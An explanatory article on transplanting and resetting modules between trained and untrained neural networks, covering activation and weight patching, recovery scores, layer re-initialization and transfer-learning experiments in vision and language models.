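# Transplanting modules between trained and untrained networks to locate learned knowledge

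## What a transplant experiment is and how its result is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In a transplant experiment, researchers put part of one network (the donor) into another (the recipient) and measure whether the resulting hybrid gains one of the donor's abilities. The aim is to find out where a trained network stores what it has learned. For example, if a network that fails at arithmetic succeeds after it receives one layer from a network that is good at arithmetic, that layer may be where the skill is stored. Researchers also run the reverse experiment, in which they reset part of a trained network to its starting weights or to fresh random ones and see which abilities disappear.

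### Networks, weights and checkpoints

A network processes its input in steps called layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a network as a chain of functions in which the first layer takes the input and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. These intermediate outputs are called activations. Each layer contains many units, or neurons, and each unit produces one number in the layer's output. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights stay fixed once training ends.

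Training begins from random initialization, in which a program fills the weights with random numbers, and the network can't yet do anything useful. Pretraining then adjusts the weights on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, narrower one. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared four versions of the same image network: one with random weights, one pretrained on photographs, one fine-tuned from the pretrained weights on a new task such as reading chest X-rays, and one trained on the new task from random weights. Most transplant experiments use donors and recipients of these four kinds.

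A module is any named part of a network, such as a layer, a block within a layer, or a whole encoder. An encoder turns an image or a sentence into activations that the rest of the network uses.

### Inside a transformer block

Language models today are mostly transformers, and so are the networks in most recent transplants. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Every module reads from it and adds a result back to it. A transformer stacks many blocks, each with two modules, attention and a feed-forward block. If x is the vector that enters, and one leaves out a normalization step that rescales the vector before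 each module, then:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector of every token so far into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token receives. The value matrix extracts what to carry over from each token, and the output matrix writes the weighted sum into the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, put the result for token i in one line:

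head output at i = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · V · O

Here a(i, j) is the weight that the queries and keys assign to token j, and V and O are the value and output matrices. The query and key matrices therefore determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so researchers have a reason to transplant each pair of matrices on its own as well as all four together.

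The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this process as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second adds a stored vector for each pattern present. This is one reason people looking for facts in a language model often start with the feed-forward blocks.

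Modules interact only through the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one with another of the same size and the hybrid network will run. The hybrid may not compute anything sensible, because the values the new module receives from the stream can be very different from those it was trained on.

### The choices that define a design

Transplanting the same layer can test different things, depending largely on the recipient. The recipient may be an untrained network with random weights, a relative of the donor, such as the pretrained model from which the donor was fine-tuned, or a network trained independently from a different random start. An untrained recipient has no abilities of its own, so any skill in the hybrid must come from the donor's part or from later training. A related recipient usually has most of the donor's skills already, so the transplant tests only the difference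 between the two networks.

Researchers also choose between moving weights and moving activations. Transplanting weights produces a new network that accepts any input. Activation patching replaces activations during one run with activations recorded in another, usually from the same network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives a standard example. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and records its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its recorded value. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the replaced activation matters for the answer.

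Patching weights and patching activations can point to different modules. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, applied both methods to a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They argue that a component can look important in activations because it collects or amplifies earlier signals, even though the ability lies in the weights of the components that produced those signals. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that an activation carries the combined results of earlier modules, so overwriting it replaces those results too. They move weights instead, and only while the model processes chosen tokens.

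Some researchers train the hybrid after the transplant and others don't. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, swapped layers between language models with no further training. The method in *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) ends with brief fine-tuning. If a hybrid is trained after the transplant, its score reflects both what the donor's layers contributed and what the hybrid learned afterwards. To separate the two, researchers need a control hybrid that has random layers in the same place and gets the same training.

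The last choice is whether to connect the parts directly or through a stitching layer, a small trained map that converts one network's activations into input for another. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) describes an early use of such a layer to join the first layers of one image network to the later layers of another.

| Work | Recipient | What moves | Training afterwards | Stitching layer |
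|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasbordes and colleagues | Related model | Weights of adjacent layers | None | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Donor's base model | Weights or activations of single components | None | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Donor's pretrained version | Weights, at chosen tokens | None | No |
| Zhang and Nanda | Same model, different prompt | Activations | None | No |
| *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* | Compatible trained model | Weights of adjacent layers | Brief fine-tuning | Optional |
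| *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* | Independently trained network | Weights of the first layers | Stitching layer only | Yes |

### Why some networks can exchange layers and others cannot

Suppose two small networks recognise shapes equally well, but in one the first hidden unit responds to vertical edges and the second to horizontal edges, while in the other the order is reversed. Each network's next layer has adapted to the order it receives, so if a researcher swaps those layers, vertical edges will be treated as horizontal and vice versa. Training doesn't favour any order, and even ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so two networks that start from different random weights will almost never have the same order. In transformers, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can also rotate the whole residual stream, along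 with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* reports that when the first layers of one photograph classifier fed directly into the later layers of another trained on the same images, the hybrid's first guess was wrong more than 99% of the time. Adding a learned stitching layer between the two parts reduced the error to between 43% and 50%, depending on where the networks were cut, compared with 43% for the intact network. The first layers therefore supplied most of the information that the later layers needed, but in a form they could not use directly. For this reason, a failed direct transplant between independently trained networks is almost no evidence of whether the donor's module holds the ability.

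In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) corrected the mismatch between two independently trained transformers by reordering the feed-forward units and attention heads of one and rotating its residual stream to line up with the other. They could then blend the two networks' weights with little or no rise in error, whereas blending without this alignment normally fails badly.

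A model and its fine-tuned version rarely need such treatment, since fine-tuning starts from an existing arrangement and moves the weights comparatively little. On clip-art images, Neyshabur and colleagues found that two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended up 178 units apart in weight space, while two trained from random weights ended up 822 apart. The contrast was much weaker on chest X-rays (200 against 255). They also blended the weights of each pair in steps. Performance held up along the whole path between the fine-tuned networks but collapsed midway between the networks trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same random weights. Blending is only indirect evidence about transplants, because a hybrid takes some layers entirely from one network and the rest entirely from the other, but the layer exchanges of Lasbordes and colleagues show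 that swapping can work between related networks too.

Shared ancestry makes an exchange likely to work, but each pair of networks still needs checking. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from a common pretrained ancestor could end up in a small number of separate regions of weight space, with poor performance in between.

The layers of an untrained recipient mix the input randomly, so a transplanted module receives signals unlike any it received in the donor, unless it sits directly after the input. Training the rest of the hybrid can correct this mismatch, but it is then unclear how much of the hybrid's performance comes from the transplanted module and how much from the new training.

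### The recovery score

A raw test score for the hybrid means little by itself. What matters is how far the transplant has moved the recipient towards the donor, and the recovery score R expresses this as a share of the gap:

R = (hybrid − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the recipient answers 20% of questions correctly, the donor 80% and the hybrid 65%. The transplant has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, so R = 45/60 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the transplant left accuracy unchanged, a negative score means it lowered it, and a score of 1 means the hybrid matches the donor. Sun and colleagues use this formula for weights, and Zhang and Nanda use its counterpart for activations, with the unpatched run in place of the recipient.

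The formula assumes that the donor is clearly better than the recipient at the task. That assumption did not hold in an experiment by Lasbordes and colleagues, who fine-tuned copies of one base model to reason in different languages, then put middle layers from the English specialist into each of the others. In French, the recipient averaged 72.36 on five benchmarks and the hybrid averaged 74.74. For the top of the scale they used a third model, which read the same French questions but reasoned in English and scored 75.04. On that scale, the swap closed 89% of the gap. It closed 83% for German, 60% for Swahili and 27% for Chinese. The Spanish hybrid scored 74.80, slightly above the reference score of 74.32.

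Using the donor's own score would have made some of these results meaningless. The English specialist scored only 37.96 on the Swahili tests, far below the recipient's 66.98. The hybrid scored 69.09, a real improvement, yet the standard formula gives R = −0.07. Using a third model was sensible, but it means that these percentages are not strictly recovery scores and are not comparable with scores measured against a donor.

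A small gap also makes R less reliable. In the example with 20% and 80%, an error of one point in the hybrid's result shifts R by less than 0.02. In the French case, the gap is only 2.68 points, so the same error shifts R by 0.37. Lasbordes and colleagues averaged over at least ten runs per benchmark, and the swap helped in all five languages, so the direction of the effect looks trustworthy, but the difference between 83% and 89% probably does not mean much.

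The meaning of a result also depends on what the score measures. Sun and colleagues scored these experiments by how closely an internal state of the model resembled a direction associated with following instructions, rather than by test accuracy. A high score therefore means that a component restored this state, not necessarily that the model followed instructions. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure in activation patching affects which modules appear important. The probability of the right answer can miss modules that hurt performance, while the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers can reveal them.

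### Sufficient and necessary

A module is sufficient for an ability if inserting it alone gives the recipient the ability, and necessary if removing it takes the ability away. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why neither property implies the other. If an ability needs both module A and module B, transplanting only one of them does not produce it, so a search for sufficient modules misses both, even though resetting either one destroys the ability. If the ability needs only one of the two, each is sufficient, but the ability remains when either one is reset because the other is still in place. In both cases the modules interact, meaning that some effect appears only when both are changed together.

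Real language models have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active when researchers disable another head. In one case they cite, the replacement made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a necessity test would have understated the original head's role by that much.

Nief and colleagues used both tests on four language models that they had fine-tuned on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They ran each pretrained model and switched in the fine-tuned weights only at certain tokens. With the fine-tuned weights active at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer, the hybrid came close to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With those weights active everywhere *except* at these two places, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The two places together were therefore sufficient, and at least one of them was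 necessary. For some models and sentences, one was enough. This part of the experiment moved all the weights at a given token, so it shows where in the sentence the new knowledge takes effect but not which layer holds it.

### Three meanings of "stored here"

The statement that a network stores some knowledge in a certain module can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

Saying that knowledge is located in certain weights can mean that those weights changed when the network learned. This is the easiest claim to check, by comparing two checkpoints, but also the weakest. In the models of Lasbordes and colleagues, fine-tuning changed all layers by comparable amounts. When they tried transplanting different sets of layers in French, the score rose materially only if the set included the middle layers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer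 in LLMs* (2025) concludes that a large portion of the changes from fine-tuning are unnecessary. Reverting some of the weights after training even worked better than freezing them from the start, which suggests that some changes help the network learn but are of no use afterwards.

The statement can also mean that these weights are enough to produce the ability. A transplant tests this directly, but the result always depends on the recipient. A layer that gives a pretrained language model a new fact relies on the recipient to do everything else, from parsing the question to spelling the answer. The same layer would probably achieve nothing in an untrained network. The donor matters too. When Lasbordes and colleagues took the middle layers from their German or Chinese specialist instead of the English one, the gain in French vanished, so swapping layers alone did not cause the gain.

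The strongest meaning of "stored here" is that only these weights hold the knowledge. Most readers probably take the phrase this way, but a successful transplant cannot establish it, because transplanting another module might have worked too. *Beyond Learning* (2026) reports that transplanting selected modules moved one language model's responses towards another's with no further training, and treats this as support for the view that the relevant computation is concentrated in a sparse subset of modules. The shift is good evidence that the selected modules were enough to have an effect. Showing concentration would also require transplanting the remaining modules, as Nief and colleagues did with their remaining tokens, and finding that the ability does not transfer.

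## Resetting trained layers to untrained values

A reset tests whether a trained module is necessary. It is a transplant in which the trained network is the recipient and an untrained network is the donor. If performance falls sharply, the network depended on something about the old weights. Many resets do almost no harm, and these are harder to interpret.

### Starting weights and fresh random weights

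Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved the weights of image classifiers before training, trained the networks, and then changed one layer at a time in one of two ways. In re-initialization, they returned the layer to its initial random weights. In re-randomization, they drew new random weights from the same distribution. They did no training after either change. In the 2022 journal version, Zhang and colleagues call a layer robust if re-initialization barely affects the test score, and critical if it pushes the network close to random guessing.

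Their simplest network had three hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Giving any layer fresh random weights reduced the network to guessing, but returning a layer to its starting weights did serious damage only in the first layer. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) repeated the experiment on 100 networks that classified digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%, each with five hidden layers. Returning the first layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy by an average of 39.9 points. The drop was 6.3 points for the second layer, less than 2 for each of the next three and 7.0 for the output layer. Fresh random weights in any layer lowered accuracy by about 87 points, to chance level.

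Neither the initial weights nor newly drawn random weights contain anything learned from the data, so the difference in their effects must come from the rest of the network. During training, the other layers adapt to this layer's initial random weights, including the order of its units. Restoring those weights largely restores this match, whereas drawing new ones disrupts it, much as directly transplanting a layer between independently trained networks does.

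A further test by Mason-Williams and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave a layer new random weights but matched each weight's sign to that of the corresponding starting weight. Compared with fully random weights, this brought the layer's outputs closer to those of the trained layer and raised accuracy. Much of what makes the starting weights useful therefore seems to be their pattern of signs, which helps determine which units become active for which inputs. A layer that tolerates re-initialization but not re-randomization may have learned very little, even though the network depends on it.

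Zhang and colleagues also tested larger networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much harder set. In VGG networks, which pass the image through a plain sequence of layers, the early layers were critical and the late ones were robust. In ResNets, critical layers were spread through the network. A ResNet adds each block's output to its input, as a transformer does, so most of the signal can bypass a damaged block. Blocks that were robust to re-initialization were usually robust to fresh random weights too.

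The table gives error rates in percent for four of these ResNets, whose names include their number of layers. The resets and other changes apply to every residual block except the first in each stage of the network.

| Dataset and network | Intact | One block at starting weights (average) | Trained with all these blocks frozen at starting weights | Trained without these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
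| CIFAR10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resets did less harm in the deeper network and on the easier task. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend in simple networks, where wider layers were more robust. They take this as evidence that a large network trained on an easy task leaves part of its capacity unused. On ImageNet, though, even untrained layers helped, since the 152-layer network made fewer errors with frozen random blocks than without them.

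Most of these networks lacked batch normalization and weight decay, two common training aids, so they performed worse than they could have. When Zhang and colleagues added them, the layers still differed clearly in robustness.

### Measuring how critical a module is

A reset is all or nothing. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, instead measured how far a module can move back towards its starting weights before the network fails. They blended the two sets of weights:

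θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_start + α · θ_trained

At α = 1 the module has its trained weights, and at α = 0 its starting weights. They also added random noise with standard deviation σ, to see whether nearby weights work as well. The criticality μ of a module is the smallest value of

α² · ‖θ_trained − θ_start‖² / σ²

over all α and σ between 0 and 1 for which the network's average training error stays at or below a chosen limit ε. The middle term is the squared distance that the module's weights moved in training.

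Suppose two modules each moved a squared distance of 100. One works at α = 0.1 with noise of 0.1, which gives 0.01 × 100 / 0.01 = 100. The other works only down to α = 0.9 and with noise of only 0.05, which gives 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400. If these are the best values for each module, the second is 324 times as critical.

Chatterji and colleagues picture the blend as a path along a valley floor, where height represents error. A non-critical module has a wide valley that stays low all the way back to the starting weights. In an 18-layer ResNet, they reset individual convolutions (the image-processing layers inside each block) to their starting weights. Most resets changed the error little, but one convolution in the second stage was clearly critical. The pattern persisted when they changed the training algorithm or the way they drew the starting weights. The sum of μ over all modules also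 ranked architectures by their performance on new data better than earlier measures did. Neyshabur and colleagues later extended the measure to fine-tuned networks and found narrower valleys in the higher layers.

The distance that a module's weights moved in training did not separate critical from non-critical modules. Neither did the spectrum of its weight matrix, which describes how strongly the matrix stretches different inputs. Mason-Williams and colleagues got a similar result with a wide range of weight statistics. How much a layer changed in training is therefore a poor guide to whether the network needs the change.

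A limit of this measure for locating knowledge is that the network may still need a module that scores zero. A score of zero means that the module's starting weights work as well as its trained ones, within the chosen error limit, but the other modules may have adapted to those starting weights.

### Resetting layers before fine-tuning

Researchers have often reset layers of a pretrained language model and then fine-tuned the whole model on a new task. The reset layers can learn along with the rest, so this measures how much the pretrained weights help the model learn the task.

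In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) reset layers to untrained values in BERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained to fill in missing words. Their three tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

When Tamkin and colleagues reset a single layer, fine-tuned performance barely changed, except that resetting the first layer hurt performance on the grammar task. They also reset each block of three consecutive layers to test whether it was necessary, and reset all the other layers to test whether the block was sufficient. These larger resets had clearer effects. Early blocks generally helped more than late ones, but the pattern varied by task. For QNLI, nearly all the benefit came from the first four layers. Resetting middle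 layers hurt the review task most, and the effects on the grammar task were spread more evenly across layers.

They then compared these results with probing, which trains a simple classifier on one layer's activations while the model's weights stay fixed. Probes on the first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks. Yet keeping those layers and resetting the rest gave large gains after fine-tuning. The early layers did processing that the later layers could build on, even though a simple classifier could not predict the answers from their activations.

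How much a pretrained layer helped also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Tamkin and colleagues reset every layer above a chosen point and fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or, for two of the tasks, 50,000 examples. With more data, more of the total benefit of pretraining came from the early layers. They suggest that a model with a large dataset can learn a substitute for the lost middle and late layers, while one with a small dataset still depends on the pretrained weights. If so, how important a layer looks can depend on how much training follows the reset.

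Tamkin and colleagues also shuffled the order of BERT's pretrained layers before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled models did little better than a model with random layers. The benefit of pretraining therefore depends on the order of the layers, not only on each layer having weights that are easy to train. This makes it more surprising that resetting a single layer has only a small effect. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers may hold overlapping information, or that the intact layers on either side may help the reset layer learn a useful function.

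In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found a case in which fine-tuning hid most of the damage from resetting layers. They studied multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. After fine-tuning on a task in English, it can often do the task in other languages too. They reset two adjacent layers at a time, fine-tuned the model in one language, and tested it in that language and in others. The table shows the change in score, in points, for a model fine-tuned to parse English sentences.

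| Layers reset | Tested in English | Tested in other languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 88.98 | 53.23 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

Resetting any pair of layers seemed to have little effect on performance in English after fine-tuning, but resetting layers 1 and 2 hurt performance in the other languages because fine-tuning did not restore what was lost. English examples could train the reset layers to process English, but did little to make them represent a French or Chinese sentence in the same way as its English equivalent. The same contrast appeared in part-of-speech tagging and name recognition, and when the training language was Russian or Arabic.

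Muller and colleagues tested whether resetting layers would do the same damage on any unfamiliar text. In a separate set of parsing runs, resetting the lowest two layers lowered the score by 0.91 points on English literature, but by 5.82 points on French translations of the English test sentences. Changing the language therefore mattered much more than changing the type of text.

They conclude that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers perform the task. The results are consistent with this division, but they don't show that alignment happens only in layers 1 and 2. The losses from resetting shrink gradually up to layer 8, and in the intact model the similarity between translated sentences keeps growing until layer 5. Resetting layers near the input also corrupts the input to every layer above them, so part of the damage probably occurs in those later layers.

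### When a reset does no harm

If a network still performs well after a layer is reset, the layer may have learned nothing the task needs. It is also possible that another layer holds the same information, or that training after the reset restored the lost performance. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can test the network before any further training, and can also reset the layer together with another that may hold the same information.

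| Explanation | Immediately after the reset | With the possible backup also reset |
|---|---|---|
| The layer learned nothing the task needs | No change | No worse than resetting the backup alone |
| Another layer holds the same information | No change | Much worse than resetting the backup alone |
| Later training repaired the loss | Performance falls, then recovers with training | Not needed to identify repair |

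Zhang and colleagues did no training after the reset, so repair cannot explain why some layers were robust. Their joint resets are also evidence against all the robust layers being idle. In the deeper ResNets on CIFAR10, resetting all the individually robust blocks together caused severe damage. Resetting every other block caused much less, and with well-chosen groups, about half the layers could be reset at once. Redundancy would produce this result, but so would small errors that are harmless individually and add up when no trained layer in between corrects them. Distinguishing these explanations requires resetting specific pairs as well as large groups.

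The repair explanation is harder to rule out in the BERT studies. Pretrained BERT has no classifier for film reviews, so researchers cannot test it on that task immediately after a reset. They could instead fine-tune BERT first, then reset a layer and test the model without further training. They could also freeze the reset layer at its random weights during fine-tuning. If performance still recovers, the other layers must have compensated, because the frozen layer could not relearn.

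One can also do the reverse and train only the damaged part. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) added noise to one layer of a small language model, froze all the others and counted the training steps until performance recovered. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) similarly replaced one feed-forward block in image and language transformers with an untrained block and trained only the new block. Replacing a block in a deeper layer disturbed the models less than replacing one near the input.

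*All is Not Lost* (2025) studies how to recover when a machine fails during training and part of the model is lost. Its experiments on a language model with 500 million parameters replaced the missing part with random weights, a copy of the preceding part or an average of the neighbouring parts, and then continued training. The paper proposes rebuilding lost parts from their neighbours, partly because adjacent layers can perform some of the same functions. Recovery can therefore reflect both repair and redundancy, so it would be weak evidence that the lost layers had learned nothing.

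These controls don't help if the test doesn't measure what the layer does. Testing multilingual BERT only in English would have missed most of the damage from resetting layers 1 and 2, however carefully the researchers had controlled for later training.

### Layer resets in language models since 2025

Recent studies confirm that some layers matter far more than others. But when Mason-Williams and colleagues tested a language model, they found almost no sign of the difference that earlier studies had found between resetting layers to their starting weights and resetting them to fresh random weights. Such a test needs the weights from before training, which developers rarely publish but which are available for Pythia-1B, an open model from 2023 with a billion parameters. Mason-Williams and colleagues reset one of its weight matrices at a time and measured how often the model correctly predicted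 the next token of Wikipedia text. The intact model was correct 47.7% of the time.

| Matrix reset | Starting weights (average accuracy, %) | Fresh random weights (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 42.2 | 41.6 |
| Attention output | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 41.1 | 41.0 |

In Pythia, the gap between the two kinds of reset is at most about one point, within the uncertainty of the averages. In the digit classifiers it was between 47 and 86 points. One likely reason is that Pythia, like a ResNet, adds each block's output to a running signal, so no single matrix has to carry the whole signal. Pythia's long training may also have moved its weights so far that the starting weights are no closer to them than a fresh draw would be. Repeating the sign test on Pythia would help show which explanation is right.

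In Pythia, resetting the first feed-forward matrix lowered accuracy by 14 points on average, so Mason-Williams and colleagues are generous in describing accuracy as typically preserved. The results also varied widely from layer to layer. In GPT-2, an older language model, replacing one attention or feed-forward matrix with fresh random weights lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the type of matrix. In GPT-2 Large, which has about six times as many parameters, the loss was 0.3 to 2.1 points. This matches the older finding that larger networks are less affected by resets. Randomizing the weights that encode each token's position, which act at the input, did far more damage in both models: accuracy fell from 39.1% to 7.3% in GPT-2 and from 43.9% to 8.9% in GPT-2 Large.

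*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that early layers were fragile. The experiments used models whose weights share a limited set of values, and randomized those values one layer at a time, either keeping or breaking their order from smallest to largest. When the order was kept, changing a middle or late layer left perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, within 10% of its original level. Randomizing the values in layer 1 of one model raised perplexity to 2,260. Late layers could also be fragile when the order was broken, and doing this in layer 28 of another model raised perplexity to 665,943. Like the sign test on digit classifiers, these results suggest that the arrangement of a layer's weights matters more than their exact sizes.

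*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* also reports the effect of disabling, one at a time, each of the 30 layers in SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. Disabling layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, while disabling layer 17 lowered it slightly. The paper classes ten layers as redundant and eight as critical, and labels layer 11 the "model brain". Perplexity alone cannot support that label, because a layer can be essential for passing on a usable signal without doing any reasoning. The most critical layer is over a third of the way through the network, which resembles the scattered critical blocks of ResNets more than the pattern in simpler networks, where the first layer mattered most.

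## Trained vision layers in untrained networks

Researchers can also reverse the reset experiment by copying trained layers into an untrained network. In vision research they usually copy the first n layers and then train the hybrid, so they need controls to separate the effect of the copied layers from that of the further training.

### A network that receives its own layers back

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. On each set, they trained an eight-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They then copied the first n layers of a trained network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the hybrid on B. They repeated this for every n from 1 to 7, with the copied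 layers either frozen or free to keep learning.

The copied layers came from either the network trained on A or the one trained on B. Copying layers from the B network and training on B again is a self-transplant, which serves as a control because the copied layers are certain to suit the task. The table compares the hybrids with a network trained on B in the normal way, which classified 62.5% of images correctly.

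| Source of the copied layers | Copied layers frozen | Copied layers keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| B (self-transplant) | Equal for 1 or 2 layers, worse from 3, worst at 4 and 5, nearly equal again by 6 and 7 | About equal |
| A | Almost equal for 1 or 2 layers, slightly worse at 3, clearly worse from 4 to 7 | Better, by 1.6% on average |

The drop in performance in the frozen self-transplant is surprising because the original network already had good weights for the retrained layers. When the network is cut after layer 4, for example, its original layers 5 to 8 work well, but training those layers from random weights did not recover an equally good set. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had learned features that work only in combination, and that the upper layers could not relearn their half while the lower half stayed fixed. The drop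 disappeared when both halves could change. Near the output, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which is apparently easy. The first two layers, which mostly detect edges and patches of colour, seem to work with almost any layers trained on top of them.

A hybrid can therefore perform poorly even when the copied layers contain everything the task needs. The self-transplant showed that specialization to A's classes did not explain the whole performance loss in the frozen A-to-B hybrids. Yosinski and colleagues attributed most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to separating layers that had learned to work together, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 to specialization.

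This kind of loss does not always occur. Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, froze the lower layers of ImageNet networks and retrained the upper ones to diagnose disease from retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Starting the upper layers from their pretrained weights rather than random ones made little difference. They suggest that the upper layers have to change so much for a medical task that their old match with the lower layers no longer matters. Their networks also used batch normalization, which the 2014 networks lacked, so the task may not be the only reason for the different result.

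Yosinski and colleagues also made the two tasks less alike by putting 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 natural ones in the other. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Layers from the distant task still did better than frozen random filters, which brought accuracy close to chance when they filled three or more layers. The comparison may understate how well random filters can perform, because training with three random layers failed to converge and other settings might have worked.

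The gain from A's layers when they could keep learning was unexpected because B already had plenty of images. The gain averaged 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Longer training does not explain it, because the self-transplants trained for just as long and did not improve. Some effect of having seen A's images evidently survived 450,000 further training steps. However, each network took nine and a half days to train, so each of these numbers comes from few runs.

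### Features or well-scaled weights

A trained layer has learned features, but its weights also have a mean and spread that suit the network. In a badly scaled layer, signals can shrink or grow until learning becomes slow, so a network that receives a trained layer might benefit from the scale of its weights alone.

Raghu and colleagues devised a control for this. For each layer of a pretrained network they computed the mean μ and the variance σ² of the weights, then drew every weight of a new layer independently from a normal distribution with the same two values:

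w ~ N(μ, σ²)

The new layer has the trained layer's weight statistics but none of its filters. If a network initialized with such layers performs as well as one initialized with the trained weights, the learned arrangement of the weights was not needed.

They scored diagnoses by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 50%. ImageNet pretraining made little difference when the networks were trained on all of the roughly 250,000 retinal photographs. It raised a 50-layer ResNet's AUC from 96.4% to 96.7% and changed that of four smaller networks by at most 0.1 points. The difference was larger when they trained the ResNet on fewer images.

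| Retinal images used for training | Random start (AUC, %) | Trained mean and variance only | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | – | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

At 10,000 images, the statistics alone have a recovery score of 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, so about three quarters of the benefit of pretraining required no learned features. At 100,000 images, the gap is too small for a meaningful score. The statistics also made the ResNet learn faster. Drawing weights from the full distribution of trained values, or shuffling the trained weights within a layer, gave about the same speed, so the exact shape of the distribution seems to add little beyond its mean and variance.

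Raghu and colleagues also copied the pretrained weights only up to a chosen point and left the rest random. Copying the first convolution brought the largest single gain in training speed, even though each later step added a whole block of layers. It helped accuracy less than speed, and with 5,000 images, copying it alone gave an AUC of 92.9%, which closes 29% of the gap between random and pretrained weights.

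They then replaced the first convolution with Gabor filters calculated from a formula. These are striped patterns that each respond to edges at a particular angle. The network learned as fast as with the pretrained filters, so the arrangement of weights in that layer does matter, but the useful part is generic enough to write by hand.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, suspected that *Transfusion* had examined an unusual case. They compared pretrained weights, trained statistics and an ordinary random start in four networks on five medical datasets, running each combination five times. Two of the networks were convolutional and two were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Convolutional networks have useful assumptions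 built in, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. DeiT, the plainest of the four networks, has almost no such assumptions and must learn these patterns from data.

The table gives their results for DeiT and a 50-layer ResNet, which are similar in size. The measure differs between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row.

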